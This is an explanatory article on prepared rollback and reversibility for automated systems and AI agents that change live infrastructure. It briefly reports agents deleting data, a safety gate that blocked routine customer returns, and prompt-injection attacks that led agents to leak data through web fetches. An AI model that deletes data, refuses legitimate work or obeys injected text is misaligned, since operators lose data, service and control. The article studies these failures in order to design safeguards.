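# Prepared rollback and reversibility for autonomous systems acting on live infrastructure

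## Background: automated changes and the way back

A rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state after a change has gone wrong. It is pre-armed if everything it needs, including the condition that triggers it, is in place before the change begins. Windows display settings provide a familiar example. When a user picks a new screen resolution, Windows applies it immediately and asks whether to keep it. If the user doesn't answer within 10 seconds, Windows restores the old resolution. (Dell's *How to Change Display Settings in Windows* gives 15 seconds for Windows 11.) Microsoft says the timer protects users from a choice they did not want. The timer matters most when the new setting makes the screen unreadable, because the user then cannot see the button that would undo it.

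The GNOME desktop for Linux once lacked this protection. In the bug report *should ask for confirmation before writting the changes*, Bacher (2008) complained that a bad setting could crash the display software and keep the user from logging in again until someone removed the configuration from a command line. Federico Mena Quintero committed a fix in January 2009. According to his notes, the program keeps a backup file of the old display configuration when it saves a new one. A restore function can overwrite the bad configuration with the backup and reset the screen. Once the new setting is live, a dialog with a time limit asks the user to confirm it. If the program crashes partway through and finds a backup file at the next login, it restores the old configuration, because the file suggests that the change never finished.

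Those are the three parts of any pre-armed rollback. The captured state records how things stood before the change (the backup file). The reverse steps restore that state (the restore function). The trigger is the condition that starts them (the expired timer), and it has to work without anyone making a further decision. The KDE desktop lacked such a trigger. Kitterman reported in *Display settings change defaults to keep, not revert* that KDE also asked whether to keep or revert a new resolution, but kept it unless the user rejected it. A user with a garbled screen was stuck with the new resolution, even though the software could restore the old one.

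"Pre-armed" is only a descriptive phrase. Engineers speak of back-out plans and fallback procedures, which are usually written steps for withdrawing a change, and a person decides whether to use them. "Automatic rollback" means that the system has its own trigger. In one of Citrix's networking products, for instance, devices at client sites go back to their previous configuration if a change cuts them off from the central controller. The controller has no such protection against a change that breaks the network at its own site. A confirmed commit, familiar to network engineers, applies the same idea as the display timer to a router.

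### Live infrastructure and how software changes it

Live infrastructure means running systems that people depend on, such as networks, cloud services, payment systems and the controls of power or water supply. Software changes these systems in several ways. It edits configuration, the settings that control how a system behaves, such as which routes a router will accept. It deploys new versions of programs. It sends control commands, for example to open a valve or shut down a server. It also performs data operations, which delete, move or rewrite records or change the structure of a database.

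Many of these changes go through a control plane, the part of a system that controls how the rest works, such as where traffic goes or which machines run which programs. One wrong instruction there can reach thousands of machines in seconds, and operators usually need the same control plane to send the correction.

Changes cause many outages even when people make them. The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, the company's method of running services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. That figure is old and comes from one company, but changes were also a leading cause of network outages in the survey for Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026). Of 122 respondents, 41% listed configuration or change management failure among the most common causes of their major network outages, more than listed any other cause, though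 that share had fallen by nine percentage points in a year. The institute expects automation to speed up recovery but also to raise the risk of configuration errors and cascading failures.

An autonomous system is software that chooses and carries out such changes without a person approving each one. One kind is the AI agent, a program in which a language model picks the next action. Under the safety requirement at issue, an autonomous system may not act on live infrastructure until the captured state, the reverse steps and the trigger are all in place.

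### Five responses to a bad change

Suppose an online shop installs a new version of its payment software, and the new version charges some customers twice. The shop could respond in five different ways, and people often call several of them "rollback".

It could restore the previous version, which is a rollback in the strict sense. That would stop the double charging but would not reverse the charges already made.

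The shop could restore from a backup, a separate copy of data kept in case the original is lost or damaged. It must do this if the new version has also corrupted the order records, because reinstalling the old program will not repair them. But if the shop makes its backups on a nightly schedule, regardless of what changes are under way, it will lose today's good orders along with the bad ones unless it has another record of them.

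It could refund the second charge. This is compensation, a further action that offsets an effect without restoring the exact prior state. The customer's statement would show two charges and a refund. Databases avoid this problem internally with transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect together or not at all. Until a transaction commits (becomes final), the database can discard it. A transfer between banks cannot be discarded once the money has moved, so a refund is the best available substitute.

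It could write and install a corrected version, which engineers call rolling forward or repairing forward. Or it could move to a safe state, a condition in which the system causes no unacceptable harm, whether or not it has been in that state before. Here that might mean taking orders but not charging anyone until someone has found the fault.

The right response depends partly on where the change took effect. For agents that modify themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) assigns snapshots to changes in an agent's own memory and compensating transactions to changes in external systems. It adds that some side effects have no remedy, so the system should identify them beforehand and control them more strictly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback more broadly, to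 include compensation for whatever has already taken effect. Under that definition, a system can support rollback and still leave extra entries on a customer's bank statement, which is a good reason to prefer a narrower definition that excludes compensation.

Engineers disagree most about whether to roll back or fix forward. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017) draws on experience at Google to argue for rolling back, even when the bug is small and a quick patch is tempting. Developers writing a patch under pressure from a manager and a growing number of user errors are almost certain to make mistakes in coding, testing or deployment. Hilton reports that hasty fixes at Google had repeatedly failed or made things worse. Even a fix that works moves the service further from a known good state, to a version that has not had the usual testing. Google therefore rolls back as soon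 as it reasonably suspects an error, and investigates afterwards.

Rollback is a sound default as long as the old version still works. If the new version changed the structure of a database, the old program may never have run against the new structure. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) therefore treats the choice between rollback and forward fix as a decision about which risk to accept. An agent may measure the damage and prepare either option, but an accountable person chooses. The same work also discusses whether a system can wait in a controlled state while that person is away. Waiting may be the most important response for an autonomous system that acts at night.

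### Why prepare the way back in advance

The basic reason to prepare a rollback rather than improvise one is that a bad change may leave the people who have to repair it without access to the system, information about it, or the calm to use either well.

During routine maintenance at Facebook in October 2021, an engineer's command meant to assess spare capacity on the company's backbone network took down every connection in it, according to Data Center Dynamics. Engineers could no longer reach the data centres over the normal network, and Facebook (2021) reports that the out-of-band network, a separate path for administrators, was down too. The failure also made the company's DNS servers unreachable. Without DNS, which translates names into network addresses, many of the internal tools for investigating outages stopped working. Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, where strong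 physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about seven hours.

In July 2022, the Canadian telephone and internet company Rogers had an outage that lasted more than 24 hours and affected over 12 million customers, according to BIV. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, a summary published by the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the outage to the removal of a policy filter from a distribution router. Without the filter, routing data flooded the core routers until they crashed, and mobile, home phone and internet service failed, along with emergency calls. Rogers's staff used Rogers phones, so the company had to give out SIM cards from its competitors. The error logs from the failed routers arrived late, and any of several configuration changes made during maintenance might have caused the failure. Rogers took 14 hours to find the cause,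 according to iPhone in Canada.

Those 14 hours are perhaps the best argument for a trigger. A rollback tied to a particular change needs no diagnosis, because if the system stops responding and nobody confirms the change, the rollback undoes it. It is less clear that this would have restored Rogers's network, since the core routers had already crashed and putting the filter back on a different router might not have revived them. The regulator's summary points instead to a limit on routing data that the core routers lacked and that could have prevented the failure.

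Google's *Being On-Call* warns that stress hormones also impair judgement, pushing people towards quick, habitual action and away from deliberate thought. If someone else's system has set off the same alert three times in a week, the engineer who gets it a fourth time will be inclined to blame that system again. Google found that teams with a written playbook restored service about three times as fast as teams that improvised, though it does not publish the data behind that estimate. If an AI agent made the bad change, its judgement is in doubt too. Vanlightly's *Remediation* concludes from incidents in which agents deleted data that an agent that has lost track of a system's real state is a poor choice to repair it, and that recovery may have to run outside the agent.

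Automated systems can also make changes faster than engineers can respond. Google typically expects an on-call engineer to start work within five minutes of an alert for a user-facing service. A service that promises 99.99% availability may be down for about 13 minutes in a quarter, so a five-minute response uses more than a third of that allowance before the engineer has done anything. An automated system can make many more changes in those five minutes, and later changes tend to build on earlier ones. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide to programming with AI agents, describes sessions in which an agent edits dozens of files in quick succession, each edit assuming that the earlier ones were right. Undoing one faulty step then leaves the rest inconsistent, so someone has to decide how far back to go.

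Another reason to prepare a rollback in advance is that there may be nothing to go back to if nobody recorded the earlier state. Vanlightly gives the example of a command that deletes a cloud server holding live customer data. The deletion is an inconvenience if there is a snapshot, but otherwise the loss may be permanent, however skilled the people trying to recover the data.

Some designs for AI agents already meet parts of the requirement. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for responding to cyberattacks, requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The script runs only when a human analyst starts it with one click. *Parallax* (2026) takes a snapshot before any action it classes as destructive, and can restore it if a user's review or a monitoring alert later shows harm. Such designs seem to be exceptions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent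 memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" among those it examined. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on AI agents with five partner agencies in May 2026. TinyFish quotes the guidance as telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback ends a harm sooner but does not undo the damage already done. McCann (2010), objecting to GNOME's confirmation dialog, noted that a bad setting still left the user with a broken screen for 30 seconds. That hardly matters on a desktop, but on a telephone network an emergency call can fail in those 30 seconds, and restoring the old configuration does not undo that failure. *Parallax* acknowledges the same limit in its snapshots, which protect the local environment but guarantee nothing about effects outside it.

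A shorter timer would reduce the damage but leave less time to judge whether the change worked. Users of the Xfce desktop have argued about this tradeoff. One wanted 30 seconds because he had to physically turn his monitor round before he could tell whether the picture was right. Someone replying on Xfce's bug tracker defended the existing 10 seconds because the dialog exists mainly for people whose screens have gone blank.

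Confirmation also takes effort even when the change was fine, which is nearly always. Red Hat's *Drop display settings confirmation dialog* (2025) proposes removing the GNOME timer because the operating system now refuses settings that the hardware cannot display and bad configurations have become very rare. Equally reliable prevention would make prepared rollback hard to justify elsewhere too, but preventive checks can fail. Facebook had a tool to catch dangerous mistakes in maintenance commands, but a bug in it let the October 2021 command through.

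## What makes an action reversible

Database designers had to decide early on which actions a computer can undo, because a machine can fail halfway through a money transfer. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) sorts actions into three types. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, do not need to be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are ones the system can undo, and it must do so if the transaction fails. Real actions are permanent, and Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or the wings of an aeroplane.

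A database makes an action protected, meaning that it can be undone, by keeping a log. When the database changes a record, it logs the old value and the new one. To undo the changes, it works back through the log and restores each old value. This does not reverse effects outside the database.

Gray also counts committing a transaction as a real action. After the commit, only another transaction can correct the update, as when an employer who has underpaid someone makes an extra payment. An update is therefore reversible only until it commits. Discarding it before then is safe only because the database hides it from other transactions. If another transaction had read the new value, acted on it and committed, undoing the update would mean undoing that transaction too, and a committed transaction can't be undone. Live infrastructure seldom hides changes this way. Routers start using a new route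 as soon as they have it, and customers see a new price at once.

### A path back to the earlier state

In automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, an action is reversible in a given state if some sequence of available actions leads from the result back to that state. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) uses a planning language in which a state is the set of facts that are true at the time. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and it makes some facts true and others false. A sequence of actions π is a reverse plan for action a in state s if π[a[s]] = s, where a[s] is the state after a runs in s.

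Faber and colleagues call an action uniformly reversible if a single sequence of actions undoes it from every starting state under consideration. Otherwise, the right sequence depends on the starting state.

A command that removes a firewall's permission for incoming web traffic, and runs only if that permission exists, is uniformly reversible, because adding the permission back always restores the original state. A command that adds the permission, whether or not it already exists, is not uniformly reversible. If the permission was absent, undoing the command means removing it. If the permission was already there, the command changed nothing, and removing the permission would block traffic that was allowed before. The firewall ends up in the same state in both cases, so an operator can't tell from that state which original state to restore. Someone therefore has to capture the state before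 the command runs, by recording whether the permission exists.

Reversibility also depends on whether the starting states include all conceivable states, only those the system can reach, or only those that meet a stated condition. The command that adds the permission becomes uniformly reversible if only states without the permission count. A claim that a command is reversible is therefore incomplete unless it states its conditions. Even when the length of the reverse plan is limited, deciding whether an action is uniformly reversible in all states is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

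### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Knowing that an action can be undone is of little use if undoing it takes a week or works only half the time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, therefore estimate how likely a return to the earlier state is, or how much time or effort it would take. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes *Reversibility-Aware Exploration*, a method that trains an estimator to predict whether a move from one state to another is more likely than the opposite move. A robot often knocks a vase off a shelf but never knocks it back on, so the estimator should learn to treat the fall as irreversible.

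This approach fails once the vase is on the floor. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) points out that an object lying out of reach looks the same from one moment to the next, so its history looks the same forwards and backwards. The estimator therefore cannot distinguish a permanent loss from an object harmlessly at rest. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that a fixed time window misses long routes back, and that a single threshold does not suit every situation. It proposes a running estimate from the agent's observations, with an adjustable number of steps allowed for the return, and connects the estimate to an explicit rollback operation.

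Shaik and Venkataraman measure recovery more directly, in simulation. They save the simulator's complete state, search for a route back to the task's normal starting conditions, and then restore the saved state. If the search succeeds, the minimum number of steps back is the recovery horizon. If it fails, they label the state irreversible. They call these labels conservative, but a search can fail even when a route exists, so they may label some recoverable states irreversible.

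They used the labels to test robots that must keep learning without anyone resetting the scene. In one task, a robot arm moved objects around a table. As the researchers gradually moved the targets nearer the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, and changed nothing else. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with one permanently lost.

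Small risks also add up. If each step has probability ε of leading somewhere irrecoverable, the chance of avoiding this for t steps is (1 − ε)^t. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000. The formula assumes a constant risk, but the risk can change. In a navigation task with a trap, one method eventually learned a route that avoided capture entirely. Every method that relied on learned resets or rollback, including the one from *Learning to Undo*, was trapped more often as the researchers enlarged the trap.

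In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) measure the reversibility of a whole task on a graded scale. They divide an AI agent's tools into four classes: tools that change nothing, tools with an exact inverse, tools whose effects a further action can compensate for, and irreversible tools. The reversibility ratio is the share of available tools in the first two classes. An agent with 20 tools, 15 of them in those two classes, has a ratio of 0.75.

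The ratio counts tools but not how often the agent uses them. An agent with nine tools for reading files and one for making payments scores 0.9, whether it pays once or at every other step. Zhai and colleagues claim that an agent taking n actions should expect at least (1 − ratio) × n actions with unavoidable costs. That would follow if the agent picked its tools at random, but the first eight steps of their test tasks are harmless or exactly reversible.

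Those tests used simulated tools and a user who changed the request partway through. As the ratio fell from 1.0 to 0.25, the quality of the agent's work after a rollback dropped from 3.70 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. An agent that knew about the change from the start also dropped, from 3.89 to 3.36, so the low-ratio tasks may have been harder. The gap between the two agents is therefore a better measure of the effect of irreversibility. It was 0.19 at a ratio of 1.0, 0.77 at 0.75 and 0.44 at 0.25. Changes of plan lowered the quality of the work more when some tools lacked an exact inverse, but the effect did not grow steadily with the share of such tools.

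### Classes for the tools of AI agents

The fullest attempt to turn these ideas into working rules comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the prior state in full, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
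- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the recording condition. The condition about outsiders is the hardest to meet on live infrastructure. For example, an agent can delete a message it posted in public, but people may have already read it. This condition resembles Gray's reason for hiding an update until it commits.

These conditions yield five Reversibility Classes. Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to call outside software. The table gives the number of tools in each class and how many of the sampled labels a reviewer later matched.

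| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy for the agent | Tools | Labels matched in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the recorded state, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 | 5 of 16 |
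| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously | 115 | 30 of 34 |

If a tool has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An unknown tool counts as R4 unless it has a trusted description of its effects. The class can also depend on the details of a call, since the same tool may either preview a file edit or make it. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are R4, but this count doesn't measure how often agents use them.

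The classes assume that a tool works as intended, so they do not cover malfunctions. An operator may lower a tool's class to R1 by arranging to save the prior state before each call. If the save fails, the original class applies again. The classifier checks only that someone has declared and confirmed the save. It does not make the copy or verify that the copy is complete.

Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools with help from an AI system. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 put the tool in a higher class and six put it in a lower one.

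The 51% figure does not measure the registry's accuracy. Sufi is a coauthor, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings proposed by the AI. AI systems also helped draft the registry, and no independent expert established the right answers. At least one of the AI's proposals was plainly wrong because it overlooked an option that lets a browser search tool write a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, where matches were fewest, although those classes make up only 9% of the registry.

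The disagreement over R1, the only class that lets an agent change something and report it afterwards, is still worrying. The review kept only one of the 31 tools in R1 and moved fifteen to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might have seen a change and who would have to reverse it. For instance, their rules exclude incidental notifications, while a reviewer may count an automatic email to a colleague as an outside observation. Two careful people can therefore apply the same three conditions to the same tool and disagree about whether an agent may use it unsupervised.

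The descriptions that come with the tools cannot replace the registry. The protocol lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not mark its effect as one that can be compensated. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their classes, 118 of 481 comparable tools received a different class from the one in the registry. For 61 of them, the difference changed whether the agent would need to ask permission.

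### Why restoring the old state is not enough

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works. In the file experiments, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases another person edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and using a three-way merge. A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from later ones. Each combination of edits and undo method gave the same result on all four versions of the file they tested.

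| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits a different paragraph | Later work erased | No rollback, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later work erased | No rollback, later work kept | No rollback, later work kept |

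Restoring the whole file always erased any later work. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. In further runs, the researchers made the initial save fail, and the system withheld the agent's edit.

In the tests on Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved version) was to step back by one. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had since added another, stepping back removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's mistake in place, though the colleague's file stayed on the disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this error by blocking the undo.

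In SQLite, a small database system, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its original state, so a test that only compared the database before and after would have passed, even though the deletion destroyed the added row.

In 1981, Gray described the problem of aborting a transaction without losing a later update to the same record. Suppose an account holds $100, a mistaken transaction adds $50 and then a legitimate one adds $30. Restoring the old balance of $100 would erase the legitimate $30, but subtracting $50 from the current $180 leaves the correct $130. This works when the log records the amount of each change and their order doesn't matter, as with addition and subtraction. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method could be generalised.

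The planning definition also needs to change, because it requires the reverse plan to return the system to s, which assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime. If w stands for the later work, the system is now in state w[a[s]], and people want w[s], the state that would exist if the later work had happened without the mistake. That state is easy to find for the bank account, but it does not exist for the SQLite table, because nobody could have added a row to a table that was never created. A rollback can detect this conflict and stop, but someone has to decide whether keeping the row matters more than removing the table.

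A sound rollback must therefore remove the mistaken effect and preserve later legitimate work. Waghmare and Sufi's evidence for this is narrow but convincing, since a few counterexamples are enough to show that a rollback can restore the starting state and still lose data. Their experiments do not show how often this happens. They used small artificial files and databases, and the later changes always came after the agent's had finished and before the rollback began. On a live system, someone may be writing while the rollback runs.

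In the tests, the undo was also sometimes incomplete even though nobody had intervened. Undoing a Git commit made in the middle of a merge restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Deleting one kind of SQLite table left behind an empty internal table that had not been there before, though few people would mind it. Restoration is only ever "exact" for the parts of the state that somebody chose to measure, and the Git comparison left out some of the program's internal records.

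### Scoring the way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a way back each time an AI agent is about to change something. A person who knows the field first writes down which tools reverse which others. Each entry carries a weight w, between 0 and 1, for how confident that person is in it. When the agent proposes a call, the gate assembles a sequence of reverse steps and scores each one:

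- An exact inverse scores w.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds at present, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- A step for which the table lists only an irreversible effect, such as a side effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. Suppose an agent wants to change a booking, and reversing the change would take two steps. The first is an exact inverse with a weight of 0.95. The second is a compensation with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, where the loss is one person's estimate of how much a fee matters. The second step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, so the sequence does too. That is below the threshold of 0.80, and the gate blocks the call. If the person had estimated the loss at 0.1, the second step would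 have scored 0.81 and the gate would have allowed the call.

Taking the minimum ensures that one irreversible step blocks the call, however high the others score. But it ignores the number of steps, so ten reverse steps scoring 0.85 each get the same 0.85 as a single one. If the scores were independent chances of success, all ten would succeed only about 20% of the time. Kang and colleagues do not present the scores as probabilities, and they describe the reverse sequence as a hypothesis, not a proof that recovery would work. The gate does not run the reverse sequence or simulate the state that the proposed call would leave behind.

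They tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six AI models. Task reward, which measures whether the agent completed its task correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of these increases came from the weaker models on airline tasks, which gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models lost reward in five of their six combinations, and both lost more than 0.2 on retail tasks.

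The retail losses probably occurred because the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which it scored as having irreversible effects outside the system. Customers routinely ask for returns, and an agent that refuses them has failed at its job. Reward also does not measure how much harm the gate prevented, and nobody checked which of the blocked calls would have been harmful.

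Even the airline gains may owe little to looking for ways to undo changes. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues restricted the gate to unconditional exact inverses. The airline's table had none, so the gate refused nearly every change the agent proposed. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent that makes many bad changes may do better if it makes fewer changes overall.

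### Time, authority and context

Both systems store their judgements by tool name, but whether an action is reversible also depends on timing. The SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested commits each update before it reports success to the agent, so a rollback command sent after that report has no open transaction to discard. The update can still be reversed if someone saved the old value beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi restored that value only if the row had not changed since. Saved copies also expire, so an action can become irreversible even if no one touches the system again.

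An action can be reversible for one party but not for another, depending on their authority. An agent may be able to cancel an employee's access to a building but not to issue a new pass, so it must rely on the security office, which can reverse the cancellation in a minute. Waghmare and Sufi put such cases in R3 even when recovery is easy. A rollback that is supposed to run unattended must therefore already have the permissions that its reverse steps need.

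Whether closing a browser tab is reversible depends on the browser and the page, so no single reversibility class for "close tab" is right in every case. When a tab containing half-written text was closed and reopened in the same study, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting. When the page had saved every keystroke locally, all three recovered everything.

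An agent's earlier actions can also change the class of its next one. Fetching a web page is normally R0, since it only reads. But after an agent has read private data, the fetch request itself could permanently disclose that data. The gate that Waghmare and Sufi built therefore raises such fetches to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet through it. In 29 of those runs, an attack on the agent had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that pauses whenever the agent writes something would have paused 18. The gate caught the other 11 because it treats web fetches as possible leaks. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have paused for permission 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. Because the runs were recordings,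 the test could not show what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

Saving a copy of a file before adding to it means the addition can be undone, so the agent no longer has to ask first. In the replay, this removed one of the 1,904 permission requests from the runs without an attack, because few recorded actions were private file edits that a saved copy could restore.

None of these measures shows how harmful an action is. On live infrastructure, a fully reversible action can still be dangerous, because an emergency call can fail before the old configuration is restored. Faber and colleagues describe applying reversible actions as safe, but they are writing about planning, where the danger is reaching a dead end from which the goal can't be reached. Some irreversible actions are also harmless. A company can't withdraw a routine notice about its opening hours from people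 who have read it, but it has no reason to want to. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep reversibility separate from severity, and say that reversibility should not replace limits on what an agent may do.

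## Preparing the reverse steps before acting

Suppose a hospital wants to move its appointment bookings from an old database to a new one while patients go on booking. It could do this in four steps:

1. Create the new database.
2. Change the booking software so that it writes every new or altered booking to both databases, and copy the existing bookings across.
3. Switch reads, so that the software looks up bookings in the new database.
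4. Stop writing to the old database and delete it.

Engineers can prepare to reverse an autonomous system's changes by logging old values before each change, taking a snapshot of the whole system, keeping the old version running, or listing an action that compensates for each step. These methods differ in the resources they need and in what they fail to restore, and a plan often combines several of them.

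### Logs, snapshots and a running copy

An undo log is usually the method that takes the least storage, because it holds only the old values that a change overwrites. The system has to write the log entry before it makes the change. Otherwise, a crash between the two would leave a new value with no record of the old one. For the hospital's third step, the log needs only one line to record which database the software was reading from.

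In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) designed an undo log for files. NaSh is a proposed shell, a program for giving a computer commands, in which a language model turns a plain-English request into a script and runs it. The script would change the real files, and the system would keep the old versions in a separate layer. Everyone could use the new files immediately, and the user could still restore the old ones much later. Another way to contain a bad script is to hold its changes in a separate layer, called an overlay, and merge them into the real files once the user approves. With an overlay, though, other programs can't see the changes before the merge, and the user can't undo them afterward.

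Those old versions take up disk space, so Gyawali and colleagues suggest that the system could discard the oldest layers when the disk fills up. This is convenient on a personal computer, but on live infrastructure a prepared rollback could disappear without anyone deciding to delete it.

A log also covers only the changes that pass through it. If an engineer edits a booking directly in the database, bypassing the software that keeps the log, the log has no old value to restore. Log entries may depend on one another. NaSh could use version numbers to detect that a later command had changed the same file. It would have more trouble if one command installed a software package and a later command installed a second package that relies on the first, because undoing only the first command would remove something the second package needs.

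A snapshot records the whole state at one moment, so nobody has to predict which parts a change might damage. It takes more space than a log, and restoring it erases any work done since.

Keeping the old version running makes rollback fastest, because engineers don't have to rebuild anything. The hospital's old database stays running for this reason after the software starts reading from the new one. In the meantime, the hospital pays for two databases, and the software has to write every booking to both. If one write fails, the databases disagree, so engineers need a program that regularly compares them. A running copy also doesn't protect against bad data, because a bug that makes the software record the wrong appointment time will put that time in both databases.

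### Sagas

Lists of compensating actions have a standard form, which comes from work on long database transactions in *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987). A long transaction holds parts of the database while it runs, delaying shorter transactions that need them. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, called a saga. Each smaller transaction commits separately, and the designer writes a compensating transaction for each, C1 to Cn.

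If every step succeeds, the system runs T1, T2 and so on up to Tn. If step j+1 fails, the system runs Cj, then C(j-1), and so on down to C1. For example, if the third step fails, the full sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. The failed step needs no compensation because the database discards it. The last compensation, Cn, is useful only if someone wants to reverse the saga after it has finished.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If the hospital cannot switch its reads to the new database, it should first stop writing to that database (C2) and then delete it (C1). If it deleted the database first, the software would still be trying to write to it.

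When a transaction is split into a saga, each step commits before the saga is over, so other people and programs can see its results and act on them. For example, a colleague might connect the hospital's statistics program to the new database the day after step 2. If the move then fails, C1 will delete a database that the statistics program depends on. Whoever wrote C1 could not have known about this connection, so C1 should check for other users before it deletes anything.

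A compensation can also fail. If C2 has to change a setting on twenty servers and reaches only seventeen, the other three are still writing to the new database, so the system must not go on to C1. It can retry C2 only if running C2 twice has the same effect as running it once. Turning a setting off meets that condition, but refunding €20 meets it only if the payment system detects that the second request is a repeat. If the retries keep failing, the system needs another way to complete C2 or a person to take over.

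In the meantime, the hospital is stuck between the old arrangement and the new one. This does little harm, because the old database still has every booking and the software can run for days with some servers writing to both databases. A designer can aim for this by choosing steps that leave the service working wherever the sequence stops.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Compensation assumes that each step did what its designer expected. If a bug has been corrupting records in some unknown way, nobody can write the compensation in advance. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a system built for this case and tried on an email server. In one example, an administrator misconfigures a spam filter, and the server loses mail until someone finds the fault. Restoring a backup would bring back the old settings but lose all the mail that had arrived since the backup was made.

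Their system first rewinds the server by restoring a snapshot of everything on it, including the operating system. The administrator then repairs the fault and can change anything to do so. Finally, the system replays what users and outside mail servers had requested since the snapshot, and the repaired server handles those requests correctly.

A program in front of the mail server records incoming requests before the server can mishandle them. It records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than the resulting disk contents, because copying those back would overwrite the repair with the old corruption. The requests also have to make sense after the repair. Mail programs often refer to messages by their position in a folder, so "delete message 12" could delete the wrong one if the repaired server has filtered out message 5. Brown and Patterson therefore gave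 every message a permanent identifier.

Replay can contradict what people have already seen. A corrected spam filter might remove a message that a user read yesterday. The system compares the original and replayed outputs, and if something has vanished or changed, it puts a note in the user's mailbox explaining why. If the user deleted a message because of text that has now changed, the system typically cancels the deletion and lets the user decide.

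Mail that the faulty server had rejected is harder to handle. Once the sender has been told of a final failure, the system doesn't deliver the message on replay, because the sender may have done something else in response. Brown and Patterson delayed the final rejection, typically for four hours, to allow more time for replay to deliver the message. The sender gets an immediate notice that delivery has failed and that the server will keep trying.

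They measured the costs with a simulated load of 10,000 users at the busiest time of day:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Added delay per session | 62 milliseconds for an empty mail delivery, 484 for the median mail-reading session |
| Log of requests | About 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users |
| Rewinding, with the option to cancel the rewind | 590 seconds |
| Rewinding, without that option | 8 seconds |
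| Replay speed | 8.8 requests a second, against at most 6.7 arriving |

The log size is an estimate that excludes the effect of a bug, which had more than doubled it. The two rewind times differ because restoring an old snapshot on the storage device destroyed all later ones. So to make a rewind cancellable, the system had to save the current state and then copy the old files forward. Better storage software could remove most of that delay.

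At these speeds, replaying half an hour of peak traffic takes about 23 minutes, so undoing a mistake made half an hour ago takes roughly another half hour. During that time, users can read their mail but not change it, and new mail waits. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether real administrators recover from mistakes faster with the system, so the measurements show only that its overhead is acceptable.

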